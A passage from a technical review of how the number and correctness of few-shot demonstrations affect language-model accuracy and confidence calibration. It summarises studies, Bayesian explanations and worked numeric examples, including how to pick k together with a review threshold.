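Adding demonstrations can lower a model's average calibration error while leaving its confident mistakes uncorrected. In the GPT-3 experiments on fact-and-reflection prompting cited in the previous section, adding demonstrations to an ordinary prompt lowered ECE but not MacroCE. The researchers suggest that demonstrations help with questions the model can answer but may only make it more confident on questions it can't. The test was small, with 229 questions from StrategyQA and 100 from a set of web queries.

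An unchanged MacroCE means that the difference between mean confidence in correct and in wrong answers did not grow. Here is an invented case in which calibration improves and that difference stays at ten points:

| | Few examples | More examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Mean confidence when right | 75% | 85% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 65% | 75% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 11 points | 7.5 points |
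| MacroCE | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With more examples, the model is more accurate and less overconfident overall, but the average confidence of its wrong answers rises from 65% to 75%. A rule that sends answers below 70% confidence to a person would no longer catch a typical mistake.

### Newer models

The LLaMA and GPT-3 results are several years old, and more recent measurements show smaller changes in ECE as k grows, though most of them leave out k = 0. Dhar and colleagues tested open models from 2025 and 2026 on eight classification tasks. For Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, accuracy typically rose with the number of examples, while ECE improved only slightly on average.

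Some tasks did worse than the average. On When2Call, where a model must decide whether to use a tool, ECE rose with k although accuracy was stable. On a task that asks the model to identify toxic Wikipedia comments, ECE moved erratically at the largest values of k. In tasks like these, a system might well use confidence to decide when to involve a person.

The same study averaged results over three models, Phi-4-mini-instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B. On a scale of 100, ECE was 19.0 for prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 18.1 for prompts with 5 to 15. The overlap between these ranges shrinks the difference, but the models differed far more. With randomly drawn demonstrations, average ECE was 10.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 25.7 for Phi-4-mini-instruct. Choosing a better-calibrated model will therefore probably help more than adjusting k within this range. Methods that correct the confidence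 afterwards did benefit from extra demonstrations, which is a separate reason to include more.

Accuracy does not always rise with more examples either. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models 200 AGNews articles with zero to eight demonstrations. They report F1, which combines the share of each class's items that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right.

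| F1 on AGNews | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

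Two of the Llama models did best with no examples. Dwivedi and Soni call some of the models "well-calibrated" at zero-shot, but they did not measure confidence. They use the term to mean that the models were already accurate.

The study is weak evidence about the effect of k, the number of examples, because it used fixed examples sorted by class. The effect of having three examples is hard to separate from the effect of which three were used and in what order. AGNews also has four classes, so prompts with one, two or three examples left at least one class without an example, which could explain part of the drop at low k. The results also depend on how answers are read. The first version of the study's answer-matching code missed labels inside longer sentences and greatly understated the scores of Llama 3.3 70B. A zero-shot prompt can therefore be a strong baseline for a model trained to follow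 instructions, and any test of k should include one.

### Dozens and hundreds of examples

Models can now take inputs long enough to hold hundreds of demonstrations. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three open base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, with 4 to 128 demonstrations on easier tasks and up to 240 on harder ones. The harder tasks were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. The study measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answer probabilities, averaged over several sets of demonstrations.

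On AGNews, going from 4 to 128 demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B less uncertain on 91% of the questions and more uncertain on 9%. Accuracy also rose. On the three-object puzzles, it took far more demonstrations to reduce uncertainty on most questions. Compared with 4 demonstrations, using 80 lowered uncertainty on 40% of the questions and raised it on 47%, while using 240 lowered it on 62% and raised it on 35%. Qwen1.5-7B's results on the puzzles varied a lot and were sometimes as good with 10 demonstrations as with 240.

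Wang and colleagues recommend using a relatively large number of examples because, they argue, it improves both performance and reliability. The evidence for performance is good, but the evidence for reliability is weaker because it rests mainly on entropy. They also report that for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of their uncertainty measure stayed high and fluctuated little as the number of examples grew. This suggests that uncertainty remained useful for ranking answers, but AUROC does not measure calibration.

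*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with up to 77 demonstrations on tasks with many classes, and plots a "calibration level" for each number of demonstrations, k. A higher level means that the prompt needs more correction for label bias, so the plot doesn't show how ECE changes with k. The study also found that two to five examples with the correction performed almost as well as 50 to 77 without it.

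Nobody appears to have published ECE for prompts with hundreds of examples. The ECE results above cover zero to eight examples for LLaMA and roughly three to fifteen for the newer open models. Dhar and colleagues tested one commercial model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with only 5, 6 and 8 examples.

There are also few measurements for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* comes closest, comparing zero and three examples on models including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, which can both work this way. The comparison covers only stated confidence, and two values of k are too few to show how calibration changes as examples are added. The largest change in the Brier score was a worsening from 0.246 to 0.272, for Qwen3-8B on trivia. The LLaMA results with written explanations are a reason to test reasoning models with particular care, though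 those explanations were short and the LLaMA models were much weaker.

### Picking k when confidence decides who answers

Many systems accept an answer if its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise abstain, ask a person or call a stronger model. The right threshold depends on the costs of reviews and wrong answers. If a review costs $1 and a wrong answer that gets through costs $10, accepting an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of $10 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of a review when p is above 0.9. This calculation works only if the confidence is calibrated, and examples can change the calibration.

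Take 1,000 invented questions, and assume that reviewers always find the right answer.

| | 2 examples, threshold 0.90 | 16 examples, threshold 0.90 | 16 examples, threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct answers accepted | 600 | 850 | 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Answers sent for review | 360 | 70 | 270 |
| Total cost | 760 | 870 | 570 |

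With the threshold at 0.90, the longer prompt is more accurate but costs more, because twice as many mistakes go unreviewed. Raising its threshold to 0.97 makes it clearly cheaper. The 200 answers with confidence between the two thresholds are wrong 25% of the time, although their confidence implies an error rate below 10%. Reviewing them costs 200 and avoids 50 mistakes that would have cost 500. A threshold chosen for one value of k can therefore be badly wrong for another, so it makes sense to choose k and the threshold together.

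The measurements so far suggest a few rules for that choice:

- **Test a wide range.** For a classification task, 0, 4, 8 and 16 would be a reasonable start, with enough demonstrations in the non-zero prompts to show each class at least once. With only one to three, ECE was often higher than with none in the LLaMA experiments, so a prompt that short needs its own evidence.
- **Do not choose zero-shot for its ECE alone.** LLaMA-30B had an ECE of only 0.048 on CommonsenseQA without examples, but it was wrong almost two times out of three. A system that used it would have to send most questions elsewhere.
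- **Keep the answer format fixed.** If some prompts contain explanations and others do not, the comparison says little about k. It is worth testing explanations as a separate choice, because they may affect the confidence more than the number of examples does.
- **Go past the point where accuracy levels off.** If log likelihood or the Brier score is still improving, a few more examples may be worth their cost.
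- **Compare the errors that get through.** For each k, find the threshold with the lowest total cost on one set of questions, then measure that cost on another set. If the budget for reviews is fixed, send the same number of answers for review at each k and count the mistakes among the rest. That comparison depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, so ECE cannot replace it.

The second set of questions matters because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. If results differ less between two values of k than between demonstration sets at the same k, the smaller k is better, since each additional demonstration makes every query longer and more expensive.

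## Why added examples make a model more confident

Added examples could make a model more confident for three reasons. They show which answers the prompt allows, and they give evidence about which task the user means. The model may also treat similar examples as separate pieces of evidence even though they mostly repeat one another. All three can happen at once, but they affect accuracy and calibration differently.

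| Explanation | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format learning | Raw probabilities jump with the first example, but shares among the labels stay the same | No change, if the answer is always the likeliest label | No change after rescaling |
| Task evidence | Rises on average, by less and less | Rises too | Good across the tasks the model's training prepared it for |
| Double counting | Rises with every near-copy | No reliable gain | Moves towards overconfidence |

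### Learning which answers are allowed

Without demonstrations, a model might give "Positive" a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.03, with the rest on other words. One demonstration might raise these to 0.76 and 0.19. The raw probability of "Positive" is then about six times as high, but only because the model is more likely to answer with one of the two labels. "Positive" still has 0.80 of their combined probability.

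LLaMA-30B shows a sudden change of this kind. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of its prediction at the answer position and the probability of its top answer. CB has three labels, and DBPedia has 14 categories for encyclopedia entries.

| LLaMA-30B | k = 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, entropy | 3.920 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.444 |
| AGNews, confidence | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
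| CB, entropy | 3.857 | 1.266 | 0.935 | 0.823 |
| CB, confidence | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| DBPedia, entropy | 4.105 | 1.438 | 0.848 | 0.718 |
| DBPedia, confidence | 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.705 | 0.671 |

On AGNews, the first demonstration raised confidence by 0.61, and the next seven added only 0.04. Without demonstrations, the model gave much of the probability to words that were not labels. On CB, for instance, its confidence without demonstrations was 0.193, so the three labels together had a probability of at most 3 × 0.193 = 0.58.

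Format learning cannot fully explain the result on AGNews, where the same demonstration also more than doubled accuracy. If the answer is always the most likely label, multiplying every label's probability by the same factor does not change the answers. The demonstration must also have changed which label was most likely.

The ECEs in the same paper cannot have been computed from these confidences, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. For CB without demonstrations, that difference is 0.500 − 0.193 = 0.307, but the reported ECE is 0.069. With eight demonstrations, the difference is 0.219 and the reported ECE is 0.181. The ECEs may come from rescaled probabilities or from different runs. So the table is good evidence of how fast the probabilities changed, but it can't show whether the model was over- or underconfident.

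### Working out which task is meant

A short prompt often fits more than one task. The review "A bleak, harrowing story, superbly told" should be labeled "Positive" if the label describes the reviewer's verdict, but "Negative" if it describes the film's mood. Earlier examples can help show which one the label describes.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to use them. Write θ for a possible task and D for the demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k). Then

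$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

The final prediction is the average of the predictions under each task, weighted by how probable each task is after the demonstrations. The prior, P(θ), is the probability of task θ before any demonstrations.

Suppose the two readings start out equally likely, and each demonstration's label is twice as probable under the verdict reading. For the review above, "Positive" has a probability of 0.9 under the verdict reading and 0.1 under the mood reading.

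| Demonstrations | Odds for the verdict reading | Its probability | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 256 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

Confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off at 0.90, because one in ten such reviews has the other label even under the right reading. A demonstration that fits the mood reading better would lower confidence. But averaged over all tasks and demonstrations, weighted by their probability under the formula, entropy never rises as demonstrations are added.

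If tasks and demonstrations occur with the probabilities in the formula, the formula's confidence is the true chance of being right given the prompt, so it is calibrated at every k, including zero. Training pushes language models toward this formula because they learn to reduce cross-entropy, the average negative log likelihood, and the formula minimizes cross-entropy over a mix of tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the standard proof of this minimum, which assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the formula.

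Calibration across a mix of tasks does not guarantee calibration on any one of them. Suppose a test set contains only verdict labels. With one demonstration, the ideal predictor assigns 63% confidence to "Positive" for reviews like the one above, although 90% of them are positive. With four demonstrations, its confidence rises to 85%. The predictor starts out underconfident and becomes better calibrated, much as LLaMA-30B did on SST-2. Hedging between tasks could explain LLaMA-30B's result, but not the overconfidence on reasoning questions.

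The prior can also be wrong for the user's task. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that the prior dominates when there are few demonstrations, and that a small set of them can fit the wrong task by chance. For example, three positive reviews also fit a task in which every review is positive.

### Small transformers with a known right answer

Nobody can compute the correct posterior for ordinary language, so researchers have trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks where they can. Agarwal and colleagues showed one transformer a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, a few pairs at a time. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain possible for a new input, so the correct confidence in each is 10%. A model with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within about a thousandth of a bit. It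 could not have memorized the answers, because it trained on only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, added uncertainty about the type of task. Half of their sequences came from a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number from 0 to 15 and wraps round at 16. The rest came from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. If the pairs so far fit a rotation, the correct probability that it is one is:

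| Pairs seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rotation | 0.500 | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.9996 |

Any single pair fits some rotation, so one pair doesn't help show that the task is a rotation. A second pair would fit the same rotation by chance only once in 15 times. Whether a jump to near-certainty after two or three examples is overconfident therefore depends on how well those examples separate the possible tasks.

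The small transformer's entropy was off by 0.12 bits on average in this test, and by only 0.01 bits on another pair of task types. But when the numbers were replaced by symbols whose order changed with every sequence, the error on rotations rose to 1.28 bits. Making the model 112 times larger did not fix this.

In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict a number and state how uncertain the prediction was. Both outputs were close to the Bayesian optimum on tasks like those in training. The researchers then changed the noise in the data from a typical level of about 1 to about 0.5, 2 or 4. The estimates of a Bayesian predictor with the old prior improved as examples accumulated. The transformers' outputs diverged from that predictor's, especially at the larger shifts,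 although training on 65,536 tasks instead of 4,096 narrowed the gap.

Transformers trained on at most 44 examples with a standard positional encoding gave much worse uncertainty estimates when given more than 44. Removing the encoding largely solved this.

Transformers can learn to update their confidence correctly, but the evidence is strongest where the test resembles the training. A language model's training text is not a known mix of tasks, and a list of solved examples is an unusual kind of text. Later training to follow instructions changes the probabilities again. When Dalal and colleagues gave their tasks to leading language models, the predictions moved in the right direction, but the gap between those predictions and the correct answer was about 55 times as large as the small transformer's. This figure is rough because they had to estimate it from a few samples and the five most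 likely tokens.

### Do language models update like this?

An exact Bayesian predictor would ignore the order of the demonstrations when order carries no information. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering them had large effects on GPT-3, so GPT-3 is not an exact Bayesian predictor.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips, generates more flips itself, and then predicts from the longer list. Its prediction may change in any one run, but it should not change on average, because the generated flips contain no new information:

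$$P(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n},\,z_{n+1:n+k-1})\bigr].$$

Here z₁ to zₙ are the observed outcomes, and the average is over the outcomes the model generates. Most models passed with 25 generated flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

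The same study measured how uncertain the models were about the coin's underlying rate. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, this uncertainty fell more slowly with added flips than it should have, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the correct decline.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that it is not exactly Bayesian, but argues that predictions can still stay close to a Bayesian reference on average. Calibration depends on how close they stay. *Position* (2025), which argues for transformers trained on artificial datasets, reports that these models mildly fail the same test. The spread they predicted shrank slightly over the first few generated values and then held steady.

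If every rate of heads is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Two further coin-flip studies examined models' predictions directly. One of them, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), found that all the models it tested started out biased towards heads. More flips moved the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule would, so the researchers attribute most of the error to the initial bias.

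The fit improved with a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ before adding each new one. The best value was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Under this rule, the total weight of the flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8.4 flips for the first model and 1.9 for the second. Confidence based on this limited total would soon stop growing. But the fit used sequences in which the rate of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through, and the discount might be milder when the rate stays constant.

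Larger models can become overconfident because they respond more strongly to the evidence in the prompt. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by showing them 100 coin flips. If 75 of the flips are heads, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 76/102, or about 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently pushed their predictions too far towards 0 or 1.

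Learning curves are weaker evidence, because several theories can fit them. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how predictions change with the number of examples. In tests with GPT-2 models, the curve was about as accurate as existing ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a modified version of the rule, in which the evidence from N examples grows as N raised to a power below 1, so a model gives added examples less weight than independent evidence deserves. If that power were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the odds in the film-review case would be 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

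### Counting the same evidence twice

The product in Bayes' rule assumes that demonstrations are independent once the task is known, but copies of the same demonstration are not. If one demonstration favours a reading by 2 to 1, four copies of it still favour that reading by 2 to 1, giving it a probability of 0.67. A model that treated the copies as independent would get odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94. The reading would be no more likely to be right, so the extra 27 percentage points would be overconfidence.

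Repetition may explain why added examples make a model more confident. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) finds that when two tokens repeatedly occur together in a prompt, the link between them strengthens. This helps the model keep to the answer format but also creates spurious links.

Zhang and colleagues ran the repetition experiment cited earlier with fewer than eight demonstrations as well as with eight. In a third kind of prompt, they repeated a single input and gave one label at the end.

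| LLaMA-7B on SST-2 | k = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different demonstrations, accuracy | 0.740 | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| Different demonstrations, ECE | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| One demonstration repeated, accuracy | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| One demonstration repeated, ECE | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Only the input repeated, accuracy | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 |
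| Only the input repeated, ECE | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

The researchers suggest that labels in the prompt help the model learn the set of answers, and that variety helps it learn the task. The last two rows are hard to interpret because those prompts show several inputs before a label, while the test question has only one input.

The paper does not report confidence for this experiment, so the results cannot show whether copies inflate it. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was between 0.64 and 0.84 with one demonstration and between 0.71 and 0.93 with eight copies. It could have risen sharply or fallen. Accuracy also rose by eight points, so the copies changed some of the answers. Double counting could have caused this improvement if the repeated evidence favored the correct answers and outweighed a poor prior, but other effects of repetition could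 have caused it too.

More direct tests use reports instead of demonstrations. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and asked for the probability of a hidden fact. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. When a source's three reports were complete copies, they should have counted as one report, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as about 2.9. With even prior odds and no other evidence, that weight would give a probability of 86% instead of the correct 65%.

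The models did not always double count. When the reports were partly dependent, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly the right weight, and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, gave them too little. The models stated their probabilities after receiving a full description of the dependence, but a few-shot prompt normally includes no description of how similar its examples are.

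The way a prompt divides its text can also affect a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented 160 words supporting one answer as either one record or four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the choice between two answers by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small open models, although the words and their order were the same. Similar demonstrations might gain weight in the same way if each has its own heading.

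Most demonstrations overlap only partly. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for reports with normally distributed errors, in which k reports with correlation ρ carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight reports are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Applying this loosely to the film reviews would give the verdict reading a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.996 if all eight were treated as independent.

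Four prompts would help to separate the explanations for a particular model and task:

- an instruction that lists the allowed labels, with no demonstrations
- the same instruction with one demonstration
- that demonstration repeated eight times
- eight different demonstrations

The tester should rescale the label probabilities in all four conditions and repeat the comparison with many sets of demonstrations. If confidence rises from one copy of a demonstration to eight but accuracy does not, double counting is the most likely cause. If both rise mainly with different demonstrations, this suggests the model is using them as evidence about the task. If only the raw probabilities rise, and not the rescaled ones, the model has mostly learned the format.

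## When examples carry wrong labels

A wrong label can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on the labels around it. If positive reviews are labeled "Positive" or "Negative" at random, the examples are evidence that the labels are unpredictable, and the model's confidence should fall. If every label is swapped, the examples are evidence for a new rule, and the model should become confident in answers that are wrong by the ordinary meaning of the words. Most real sets of examples have a few wrong labels among many correct ones.

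### What an ideal learner would do

Suppose a learner can always tell which label a film review would ordinarily get, but doesn't know how often the labels in this prompt agree with the ordinary ones. It starts out expecting 90% agreement, about as firmly as if it had already seen ten labels, nine of them ordinary. If m of the k demonstrations carry the ordinary label, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{next label is the ordinary one})=\frac{9+m}{10+k}.$$

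| Labels in the prompt | k = 0 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| A quarter wrong | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random (half wrong) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| All flipped | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Random labels pull the probabilities towards an even split, which would be 25% each if there were four labels instead of two. Flipped labels lower the learner's confidence at first, but it then recovers. After eight examples, the learner gives both labels about the same probability, and after 100 it gives the flipped label a probability of 0.92. Low confidence under flipped labels can therefore be a stage in learning the new rule.

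*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models trained on artificial tasks. As the researchers randomized more of the answers in the prompt, accuracy fell smoothly and the models' estimate of the noise in the data rose in proportion.

### Calibrated to the truth or to the demonstrated rule

Whether this learner is calibrated depends on the labels used to score it. The table shows how its answers after 100 demonstrations score against the ordinary labels and against labels produced the same way as those in the prompt.

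| Labels in the prompt | Confidence | Accuracy and ECE, ordinary labels | Accuracy and ECE, labels like the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.99 | 100%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.01 |
| A quarter wrong | 0.76 | 100%, 0.24 | 75%, 0.01 |
| Random | 0.54 | 100%, 0.46 | 50%, 0.04 |
| All flipped | 0.92 | 0%, 0.92 | 100%, 0.08 |

The learner stays close to calibrated to the demonstrated rule throughout. Measured against the truth, it becomes badly underconfident under random labels and severely overconfident under flipped ones. A user who gives "urgent" a special in-house meaning wants calibration to the demonstrated rule, but one whose labels contain mistakes wants calibration to the truth. Even an ideal learner can do poorly by that second standard if it treats the labels as correct.

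Mistakes in the test labels blur this distinction. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction counts as correct when it happens to match a wrong label. With two labels, true accuracy a, and a share ε of wrong test labels unrelated to the model's own errors, measured accuracy is

$$\tilde a=a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon.$$

If a model is right 95% of the time and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%. If the model correctly gives its answers 95% confidence, it would look nine points overconfident. Demonstrations and test questions often come from the same pool, so both may contain the same kinds of mistake.

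### The dispute over random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reported that correct labels hardly matter. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations from one of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's labels. Each model predicted in two ways, from the probability of each label given the input and from the probability of the input given each label. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of the 12 combinations of model and method. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

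Showing the possible labels mattered more. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the task. This fits the format learning described in the previous section. But some of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

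Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages hid large effects. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracies. In their own set-up, accuracy fell by an average of 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. On a two-label task, about half of random labels are wrong, so that slope implies a loss of about 15 points.

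The slope varied from slightly below zero to 0.815, and was small mainly on tasks where the models performed poorly. Predicting the input from the label also made accuracy less sensitive to wrong labels, as did the label-bias correction by Zhao and colleagues. An average over tasks of such varied difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much wrong labels would reduce accuracy with a particular prompt.

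Kossen and colleagues looked at probabilities, which neither of those studies did. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, replacing the demonstration labels with labels drawn at random from the training set. They used their one-pass method to track the effect as examples were added.

With LLaMA-2-70B and as many examples as would fit, random labels lowered the average log likelihood by 0.51 nats on SST-2 and 0.80 on AGNews. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so a drop of 0.51 multiplies the probability of the true label by e^−0.51 = 0.60. This ratio is a geometric mean over the predictions, and single predictions can change much more or less. The same conversion for other models gives:

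| Probability of the true label, random labels relative to correct ones | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.46 |

A change of this size may not show up in accuracy. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.95 after correct examples, multiplying by 0.60 leaves 0.57, which still produces the right answer on a two-label task. On SST-2, random labels raised the Falcon models' entropy and lowered their log likelihood, but only Falcon-40B lost much accuracy. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, sometimes falling almost to the level of guessing, so part of their drop in likelihood came from changed answers.

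Kossen and colleagues offer several reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect from wrong labels. The earlier study didn't measure probabilities, mostly used 16 examples, and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. In the later experiments, wrong labels did more damage as the number of examples grew, and usually did more in larger models. The two results are compatible when the model is small, the prompt is short, and the model either already knows the task or can't do it. Neither result justifies being careless about labels in a long prompt for a capable model.

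### A few mistakes among correct labels

Wrong labels lower the ideal learner's confidence long before they lower its accuracy. Given 100 examples with 40% of them mislabeled, it gives the ordinary label a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.99 when all labels are correct. Its answers stay the same as long as that probability is above one half.

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) also reports that performance was largely unaffected with up to 40% of the input-output pairs wrong. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) found that accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels in seven models of around one billion parameters. Adding demonstrations helped most of the models when 75% of the labels were correct, but lowered accuracy when 25% or none were.

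Among recent papers, *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing confidence. The team flipped a growing share of demonstration labels and used rank correlation to measure how consistently the prediction's entropy rose with that share. A correlation of 1 would mean that entropy rose every time more labels were flipped.

| Rank correlation between share of flipped labels and entropy | AGNews | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
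|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

On AGNews, all four models fairly consistently became less certain. The smaller LLaMA-2 model hardly responded on arithmetic or on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a text. The correlation shows how regularly uncertainty increased, but not by how much. If entropy barely changes, the model may have ignored the wrong labels, or it may have followed them confidently, which would be much worse.

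The pattern of the mistakes also matters. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested classifiers that choose from a supplied list of options and give each one a probability. On one banking query, the model Jev chose a wrong option with 68% confidence when it had no examples. When it was given three similar queries with correct labels, it chose the right option with 99% confidence. When the same three queries had wrong labels, it chose a different wrong option with 82% confidence, which was higher than its confidence with no examples.

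Bodner's larger comparisons measure only accuracy, but they suggest when this is likely to happen. On requests that showed three correct examples, he relabelled examples with either several different wrong options or a single one. Using a single wrong option lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than using several. When a labeller repeatedly confuses two similar categories, the false evidence accumulates for one option instead of being divided among several. Careless or automatic labelling tends to produce this kind of repeated error, for instance when an annotator misreads one category's definition.

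The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of examples with correct and flipped labels, in different orders, and predictions leaned towards whichever labelling came last. A mislabelled example just before the question will probably do more harm than the same example at the start of the prompt.

### Following a flipped rule

When every label is flipped, a model that learns the new rule will score below chance against the ordinary labels. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* to test which models follow the examples. They gave each model 16 examples per class and flipped a rising share of the labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no further than around 50%,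 so they lost the ordinary rule without adopting the new one.

Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels in the prompt. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes reversing this effect by training models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. These models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones at every size tested, although their training included no flipped labels.

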